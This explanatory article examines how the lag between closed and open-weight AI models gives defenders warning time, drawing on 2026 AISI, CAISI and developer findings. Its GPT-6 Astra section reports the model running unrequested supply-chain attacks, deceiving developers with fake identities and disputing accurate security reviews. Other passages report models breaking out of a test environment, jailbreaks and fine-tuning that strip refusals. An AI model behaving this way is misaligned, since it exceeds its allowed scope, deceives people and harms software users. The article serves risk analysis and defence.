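# The lag between closed and open-weight AI models as warning time

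## Why a closed model's abilities can serve as advance notice

The lag between closed and open-weight AI models is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. People can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls, such as a website, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. In recent years the most capable models have mostly been closed, and open-weight models of similar ability have followed some months later. So when tests show that a closed model can help someone break into computer networks or produce a pathogen, people outside any developer's control will probably have a model with the same ability before long. Governments and companies can use the time in between to prepare. Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from about four months, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading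 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), to about eight months, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Weights, tests and safeguards

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, which is very expensive for the most capable models. Running a trained model costs far less, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can do it without the developer's help or knowledge. They can also change how the model behaves by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. According to AISI, open weights let users host a model privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to special tasks, and do safety research that needs direct access to the weights. AISI also counts it as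 an advantage that no provider can alter or withdraw a model that users depend on.

Developers and government institutes test for dangerous abilities by giving models tasks that stand in for parts of an attack. In cybersecurity, AISI gives models short problems, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and simulated company networks where they must carry out a whole intrusion by themselves. One of these intrusions takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In biology, some developers run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the work of making a weapon. A published finding that a closed model has a dangerous ability serves as advance notice when people read it as a forecast that open-weight models will later have the same ability.

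Even after such a finding, customers of the closed model may not be able to use the ability freely, because developers surround their models with safeguards. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests, and filters scan prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. Developers also monitor accounts for abuse, ban offenders, and may limit the most sensitive functions to vetted users. These safeguards can fail. Some users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals, and weights can leak. Meta's Llama appeared online in 2023, one week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). Still, a developer who learns of a jailbreak in a closed model can fix the model for every user at once.

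### What a developer gives up on release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can do about misuse after launch: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a user who runs the weights on a private machine can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, so downloaded copies include it, but fine-tuning can remove it. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive such tampering, with limited success so far. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques.

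Many users lack the skill or motive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. That offers little protection, because one capable group can do it for everyone else. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, describes how a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download and run. Sometimes the safeguards don't even need to be removed. When AISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks, it got past the occasional refusal by retrying the task.

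A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo that release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025 and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, and users now download it more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If testers found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could stop distributing it but could not reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

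Defenders can therefore get little protection against a released model from its developer. They have to find it elsewhere, for example in the software that attackers target or from the companies that sell laboratory materials. Bernardi and colleagues use the term adaptation for measures that reduce the harm from a capability without trying to limit its spread. They group these measures by the point at which they act. Against an AI-written email that tricks an employee into giving up a password, for example, a company can make staff contact details harder to find, train employees to recognise the trick, or limit what a thief can do with stolen files.

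### Falling costs and the adaptation buffer

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues for treating the lag as time to prepare. She accepts most of the reasoning for keeping dangerous models out of general circulation: AI is becoming more capable in coding and science, this could make very harmful attacks much easier, some people would attempt them, and no reliable defence exists at present. But she rejects the conclusion that managing the danger requires a strict and lasting regime that tracks advanced chips, locks down the weights of misusable models and relies on technical safeguards.

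Her objection rests on costs. The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching that same level again falls steeply. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had described the mechanism two years earlier. They write performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on computing:

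p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as researchers find better algorithms. Chips for machine learning have doubled the operations they deliver per dollar about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the operations needed for a fixed accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which is close to the observed fall. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of nearly 3.8 a year. Pilz and colleagues give thinner evidence for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later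 the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

As training becomes more efficient, developers with small budgets can match older models, while those with the largest budgets can reach new levels of performance. The largest investors therefore tend to encounter a dangerous ability first, and others reach it later. Pilz and colleagues call this interval the "critical period" and urge governments to use it. An open-weight release gives others the ability sooner because they don't have to pay for training. Over time, more developers can afford to train a model with that ability, and only one of them has to publish the weights for everyone to have it.

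Toner uses the two cost trends to distinguish frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy has a frontier target if it concerns whatever systems are most advanced at the time, such as a government's effort to learn how quickly developers are approaching human-level AI. Only a few organisations can afford to work at that level, so a regulator can keep track of them. A policy has a fixed-capability target if it concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox at home. More people can afford that ability each year, so the restrictions have to reach further. Export controls on chips, for example, may limit how many countries can build computing clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they will not stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

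Toner compares the second case to a world where a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which argues against extraordinary controls on AI, notes that real nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck.

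But if such restriction fails, the danger remains, and Toner criticises supporters of open models who do not go on to address it. She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen its defences. In cybersecurity this could mean teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect and building the newest AI abilities into defensive software. In biology it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

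She names two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to take limited measures that delay wide availability. She objects to indefinite restriction, but she values the existing custom of keeping frontier models private because it provides this delay. The other is to forecast earlier, so that preparation can begin sooner. She thought the buffer for one danger had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

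Toner grants that defenders with the newest model will beat attackers with an older one in some cases, and treats this as one use of the buffer. Some people argue that defenders can always win this way, so the frontier matters after all, but how well it works depends on the field. A stronger model may well find software flaws before a weaker one can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt, however, that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

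A forecast based on the lag can be wrong. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

### Notice, arrival and the window between them

Four dates describe the spread of any one capability. Let C be the date on which a closed model first has it, and N the date of notice, when someone publishes the finding. Let O be the date on which an open-weight model reaches the same level, and A the date of arrival, when people outside any developer's control can use the capability in practice. The lag is O − C. The preparation window, W, is A − N. The two differ if the finding comes out late, or if attackers need time to put a new model to work. If defenders take time D to decide what to do and time R to deploy their defences, then:

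W = A − N, and preparation succeeds only if W > D + R

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a closed model on 1 March that can take over the controllers of municipal water pumps, and publishes this finding on 1 May. An open-weight model with the same ability comes out on 1 September, and criminals have it working by 1 October. The lag between the models is six months, but the warning window, from publication to criminal use, is five months. The water companies and their regulator spend two months agreeing on a remedy, and the companies take four more to install new control software. They finish on 1 November, a month after criminals have the model working. If they install the software at an even pace, a quarter of the pumps are still exposed on 1 October.

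Toner's two measures, earlier disclosure and a delayed open-weight release, move the two ends of this window. If the developer had published its finding on 1 March, the window would have been seven months, and the companies would have finished with a month to spare. Delaying the open-weight release by two months would have had the same effect, but this is less dependable because it works only if no other developer releases an equal model first. Defenders can also reduce D + R, the time they need. With a plan ready in advance, the regulator might have decided in two weeks, which would have brought D + R to four and a half months.

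In practice nobody knows these dates beforehand. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore replaces them with probabilities. In his model a developer gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights after τ years. The head start protects people only if the defenders finish deploying before publication and also before sophisticated adversaries get an adequate substitute by another route, such as stealing the weights, buying access through intermediaries or training a model of their own on the closed model's outputs. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, the probability of success is:

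[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

If deployment takes two years on average (μ = 0.5), a substitute takes three months (λ = 4), and the developer waits one year, the probability that defenders finish in time is about 11.0%. An endless wait would raise it only to 11.1%. With Commey's baseline rates, where deployment takes about five months and a substitute just over a year, a one-year wait gives roughly 70%. Commey chose all these rates for illustration. The formula also assumes that defenders are equally likely to finish at any moment, which overstates their chances in short windows because real upgrades take some minimum time. Even so, Commey's point holds that the length of a window is of little use without knowing how fast defenders work and by what other routes attackers can get the same ability.

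The time to decide is easy to underestimate. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which a society assesses a risk, chooses a response, then carries it out and measures the result. Notice helps with the assessment, while D and R cover the rest. They point out that it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. The blogger Scott Alexander is more pessimistic, arguing in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the public hates preparing for a threat and loves reacting to one, so governments will act only after a first attack. If he is right, D begins only after that attack, and a longer lag would help only defenders who act without waiting for politicians. Alexander accepts this for hacking and, with more hesitation, for bioterrorism, because he expects small attacks to come before very large ones. He concedes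 that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small attack might never come.

Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, without any new release. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and excludes loss of control, the risk that AI systems themselves escape human direction, because societies have long experience adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than they are. Alexander does apply the lag to that risk, and suggests that trustworthy closed models could use their lead of about six months to warn people about dangerous open-weight ones. This would require closed models that reliably do what their developers intend, and he acknowledges that nobody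 yet knows how to build them.

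## What tests of closed models reveal, and when

A finding about a closed model gives defenders useful notice only if it meets four conditions:

- Someone makes it before an open-weight model with the same ability exists.
- The people who must prepare get to read it.
- It describes the ability closely enough for them to decide what to protect.
- It is likely to hold for other models as well as the one in the test.

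Findings about AI models regularly miss one or more of these.

### Open-weight models with no closed predecessor

Among general-purpose language models, a closed model usually comes first. But biologists also use specialised models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their makers often publish the weights straight away. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this in 2025 with Evo 2, a large model that can write new DNA sequences. As far as outsiders know, there was no closed equivalent months earlier whose tests could have served as a warning.

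Defenders' first warning of such a model is its release, so they have only as long to prepare as attackers need to put it to use. Government testers may not be looking for such models either. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, concentrates on general-purpose language models.

The developer can test a specialised model before releasing it, but users may change it afterwards. The Evo 2 team left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data to make the model poor at designing them. In October 2026 AISI reported that this kind of filtering was effective in open-weight protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning. A reassuring test result at release may therefore be a poor guide to the versions other people make later.

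Keeping a biology model closed may not give a long warning either. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biology tools from limited information. If they can, the paper that announces a closed tool also helps others copy it.

### Findings that come out late

A closed model can exist inside a company for months before outsiders hear what it can do. OpenAI published its first warning about the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model was already in training when the company paused part of its work over a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face. OpenAI has not said when Astra acquired its cyber abilities.

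This private period also affects measurements of the lag. AISI counts from the release of a closed model to the release of a comparable open-weight one, because those dates are public. If a closed model had an ability for three months before its release, AISI's figure leaves out those three months.

Developers have some reason to keep dangerous test results quiet. In June 2026 the US government banned worldwide access to Anthropic's cyber-capable Mythos model and blocked OpenAI's latest release, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that such decisions reward concealment, because the government restricts whatever it happens to hear about. Executives who found dangerous biological abilities in their next model might hesitate to report them if no rule required it, and policymakers would lose time to prepare.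 OpenAI's conduct in August does not fit this prediction, since the company published its warning about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion.

Government testers hold findings back too. AISI found that the cyber lag of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months, but it didn't publish this figure until July 2026, when it already had a newer estimate of 4 to 7 months. Until then, AISI's best public figure was the gap of 4 to 8 months in its December 2025 report, which came from outside data on general performance. Defenders who relied on that figure would have hurried slightly more than AISI's private one justified, so the delay probably did little harm. But it kept them from seeing that the cyber lag was getting shorter.

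Results from testing a model before its release may not be published until after its release. OpenAI says that AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. The results came out on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after the model went on sale, as the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. AISI had shown them to the British prime minister shortly before they were published. Private briefings help officials, but hospitals and water companies can't act on results they haven't seen.

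A finding can also be out of date when it appears. After AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version that did better and completed both of AISI's simulated networks for the first time.

### Findings with too little detail

Developers often publish a risk level instead of describing what a model did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous abilities, has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A High model can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial plants. At one point OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. That is sensible for a developer, which has to prepare safeguards before the evidence is complete, but defenders learn from it only that any new model might have these abilities.

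The phrase "cannot rule out" causes a similar difficulty. It means that a model did too well on tests for its developer to conclude that it falls below a threshold, though it may not have reached that threshold. A power station operator cannot tell from the phrase which equipment is at risk, or how much money and skill an attacker would need.

Government reports can also leave out which model produced a result. In its December 2025 report, AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (statistical range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for viral recovery, the laboratory work of producing live virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. This describes the ability fairly well, but AISI set out to show trends rather than compare particular models, and it did not tie the result to one. Without a model's name and release date, readers can't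 add a lag to estimate when an open-weight model will follow. AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks, because publishing them could help attackers.

### Findings that hold for one model only

A finding about one model can be used to forecast others only if they are likely to develop the same ability. Tests run with safeguards switched off are the most useful for such forecasts. They overstate what ordinary customers can do with the closed model, but they come close to measuring what people could do with an open-weight equivalent, because users can remove its safeguards. Defenders learn almost nothing about later open-weight models from a test in which a closed model refuses to write malicious code.

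A model's test results also depend on its scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and work through a long task in steps. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, AISI found that the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. People can attach similar scaffolds to an open-weight model after its release, so an early test may understate what it will later do. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did little to optimise their set-up.

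The lag may also differ between fields. AISI warns that its estimate of 4 to 7 months applies to cybersecurity and does not support inferences about other abilities. The estimate therefore cannot be used to predict when open-weight models will match a closed model that can help produce a pathogen.

What a model can do is a better basis for forecasting than what it tends to do without instruction, which depends heavily on how its developer trained it. Even two tests of the same model can give conflicting results about these tendencies, as they did with GPT-6 Astra.

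### GPT-6 Astra, August to December 2026

In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the warning of 7 August, the company said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then an unreleased model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions without a person guiding it:

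- It can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI gave no scores and named no affected software. Defenders could learn that a model might soon attack well-protected systems by itself, which is a reason to speed up existing security work but gives little help in choosing what to do first. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described tighter monitoring and reported that many Astra workloads remained paused, but it gave no new information about what the model could attack.

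The statement of 1 September was much more useful. OpenAI now said that Astra met the Critical threshold and described some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. All 20 had become public between June and August 2026. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

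In tests led by human experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser. When the browser opened a web file, the attack escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. A company could conclude that it should update browsers and operating systems faster and limit what an intruder can reach from one employee's computer. OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system, or say how often the attacks worked or what they cost. It was reporting the two previously unknown V8 flaws to the software's maintainers, who therefore got better warning than anyone else.

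*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports tests on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

On 28 September AISI published tests in which Astra attacked simulated software projects outside its assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. AISI had tested the model before its release, with the classifiers that block cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security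 reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope, the attacks became occasional but did not stop. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

OpenAI had published quite different results from its own simulated tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra drew about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These results do not necessarily conflict, since the tests put the models in different situations, but they give little basis for predicting how often a future open-weight model would attack without being told to. The attack methods are more informative, because a criminal could instruct an open-weight model of similar ability to deceive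 maintainers in the same way. People who run open-source projects can therefore prepare for false contributors and staged review comments. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* shows that OpenAI had already described AISI's tests in the documentation it published at Astra's launch, so they could have started preparing a few weeks earlier.

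AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, provides the most detailed evidence. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The models had to obtain a stored form of an administrator's password without hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

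The test was easier than a real intrusion in several ways. No security staff watched the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget or a skilled human operator could improve them. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI also considers the results support for OpenAI's Critical rating. This outside support came three months after the rating.

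The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, published specific advice the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the agency's recommendations, including fixing flaws within hours instead of days and disconnecting old systems that nobody can properly update or monitor. The agency also warned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

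Adding a lag of four to eight months to 1 September 2026 gives a projected arrival between 1 January and 1 May 2027. This is arithmetic, not a forecast. It assumes that open-weight developers will follow Astra at their recent pace, despite AISI's caution about sudden jumps in ability, and that people can use an open-weight model as soon as it appears. Counting from the warning of 7 August would move the range to early December through early April, but September fits the usual method better because OpenAI released Astra that month.

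How much warning a defender had depends on which finding they needed. A company that acted on the browser evidence of 1 September had four to eight months. The operator of a Windows network that waited for the Zero Energy results had one to five months, because AISI published them in December, although the model they covered had been on the market since September.

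## When a capability counts as having arrived

The projection for GPT-6 Astra assumed that attackers gain an ability on the day an open-weight model with matching test scores comes out. In practice some attackers gain it earlier, by building better tools around a weaker model. Many gain it only later, when somebody releases a version they can afford to run. Two more dates therefore belong beside C, when the first closed model has an ability, and O, when an open-weight model first matches that model in the same test:

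- T, when the first open-weight model matches the closed one with or without added tools and further training.
- P, when a matching version is cheap or small enough for ordinary users.

T cannot fall after O, because a model that needs no extra help also counts towards T. Suppose a closed model released in February solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks with a simple set-up. An open-weight model released in April solves 45% with the same set-up, and in May someone publishes a toolkit that raises its score to 61%. In July another open-weight model solves 60% without the toolkit, and in December a company releases one that does so on a single graphics card. Then C is February, T is May, O is July and P is December. If the toolkit also raises the closed model's score to 75%, the gap in May is 14 points, down only slightly from 15 in April. But people outside the developer's control have had the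 ability the closed model had in February since May.

### What a test score leaves out

Comparisons of closed and open-weight models usually measure ability, and testers often switch off some of the closed models' protections. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June 2026, with versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their filters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it unmodified. The assessment therefore compared versions of American models that the public cannot use with a model that anyone can download. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its public models can build exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, but only after it had turned its safeguards off.

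So an open-weight model can be the strongest tool an attacker can get even though it trails on benchmarks. Let s_o be the open-weight model's score, s_c the closed model's score without safeguards, and b the share of the closed model's successful work that its safeguards would block. The attacker gets more from the open-weight model if:

s_o > (1 − b) × s_c, which is the same as b > 1 − s_o / s_c

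CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and GPT-5.5 at 40.7% on ExploitBench. By this measure, an attacker gets more from GLM-5.2 once GPT-5.5's safeguards block more than about 47% of the work it would otherwise complete. For Kimi K3, a later open-weight model that scored 32% according to NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, the break-even point falls to about 21%. This calculation is crude because safeguards do not block work at random. A patient attacker may get around a refusal by trying again, and a block at the last step can make all the earlier steps useless.

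In some tests, closed models refuse close to 100% of tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, in which the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark. The open-weight GLM-5.2, a few months behind in ability, refused none of the tasks. GLM-5.2 is therefore more useful to someone who cannot get past Opus 4.7's refusals.

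An attacker who runs a model privately also escapes monitoring and account bans. Nine days after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a consultant at the security company GuidePoint, who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could bypass its refusals. These discussions show interest, but they don't show that anyone had used the model successfully in an attack. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agents can run on either closed or open-weight models, so the attackers could have used either kind.

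### Misuse of closed models

Some attackers do not wait for open weights. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The group misled the model about the purpose of the work and broke into a small number of the organisations. It could have downloaded an open-weight model but chose a closed one, presumably because it was better at the job.

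Jailbreaks are common enough that others could do the same. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request, and according to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai discovered hundreds of them for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and for Grok 4.5, which xAI makes. Misuse also extends beyond hacking. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes models as useful to people who try to misuse the company's platform for surveillance and weapons development.

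A group that can deceive a closed model may be able to use a capability soon after C, so defenders who time their preparations to open-weight releases will be late for such a group. The developer of a closed model still has some control. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, banned the accounts and warned the organisations, and it could use what it learned to improve its safeguards. Developers can see and report misuse of their closed models, while comparable misuse of an open-weight model comes to light only if a victim or investigator finds traces of it. The number of reported cases is therefore a poor guide to which kind of model attackers prefer.

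### How often open-weight models refuse

In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of them, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. One of the American models in the evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so the difference may be due as much to how each developer trained its models as to whether it published the weights. The announcement also had a political purpose. It quoted the US commerce secretary saying that American AI "dominates" and grouped the jailbreak results with findings about Chinese propaganda, but the difference in jailbreak results is too large for this framing to explain.

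CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 in July 2026 were more mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as planning sabotage or evading common defences, and tried 30 public jailbreaks on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the most effective jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, which allow up to 300 messages each. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

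This helps explain why SaferAI found no refusals. GLM-5.2's training seems to have taught it to recognise requests that sound criminal. A request to build an exploit for a particular flaw can come from a security researcher, and the model treats it as ordinary technical work. AISI also found that safeguards largely did not interfere with its tests of recent open-weight models. An attacker can present most of the work of an intrusion as ordinary technical tasks, so a high refusal rate on openly malicious requests gives little reassurance.

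CAISI regards its refusal results as a lower bound on misuse, because it tested with prompts alone and people who hold the weights can remove the refusals. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, while keeping most of the model's ability at normal tasks. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers distrust open-weight ones, but its result agrees with what government testers and academic researchers had found for earlier models. A higher refusal rate therefore does little to delay a capability's arrival.

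### Added tools and further training

Elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do, includes providing scaffolds, programs that let the model use tools. In 2025 Anthropic reported that language models without special cybersecurity training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers when given a suitable toolkit.

Further training can improve a model even more. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to KrASIA, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie said GLM-5.3's gains came from additional training on the same 743-billion-parameter base model. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. It also took full control of a program's execution in 4% of the tasks on a harder internal benchmark, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed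 every time.

If Tang's account is right, another organisation could in principle have downloaded the weights that Z.ai published in June and trained them to reach much of GLM-5.3's cyber ability. Few could have done so, because Z.ai used training exercises that resembled several days of a senior engineer's work and required computing clusters. A well-funded state might manage this, but a small criminal group probably could not.

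AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated open-weight models. This is a judgement, because it did not run an optimised version. The cases above might suggest a larger effect, with better tools and training closing most of the gap between open-weight and closed models.

One of AISI's own tests is consistent with a larger effect. On its 32-step simulated intrusion, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble planning such a long task. A program that keeps notes and divides the work into parts might get it further if the problem was planning, but extra tools would probably help less if it lacked the skill. AISI could test this by giving both models the same improved tools and seeing whether GLM-5.2 still stalled.

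Even if the closed model gained just as much from the tools and the gap stayed the same, T would come earlier, because attackers only need to match what the closed model could do in February.

iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 in a purpose-built set-up. Epoch gave the model access to public changes in the browser's code that had not yet reached users. For each of the six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the model built an attack that could read files on a computer when its user visited a web page. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost roughly $1,000. Good tools thus made an open-weight model dangerous to one widely used browser, but the same approach failed on Chrome even after Epoch had spent about $100,000.

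### Price and size

For a small group of attackers, the cost of running a model can matter more than what the model is able to do. They can pay a company that hosts it, rent servers to run it themselves, or buy hardware.

Open-weight models are often cheaper than the closed models they match. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models, so what others pay may differ.

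Z.ai supervises users who buy access from it at its advertised price. To avoid this supervision, a user has to run the model privately or find a host that does not monitor use. Tests by AISI and CAISI show that GLM-5.2 works outside Z.ai's service. CAISI ran it on servers with data-centre chips, which a criminal group could rent but few people own.

A model has to be much smaller to run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. In Epoch's data, for example, OpenAI's closed model o1, released in December 2024, answered 75% of the questions on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. LG's open-weight EXAONE 4.0 32B, which is small enough for the card, reached 74% in July 2025, seven months later.

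Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The lag is probably longer still for hacking, because an intrusion can take hundreds of steps and a model that answers exam questions well may lose track halfway through. Epoch's list of its research on the subject, *Open-weight models*, had no newer estimate for consumer hardware as of late November 2026.

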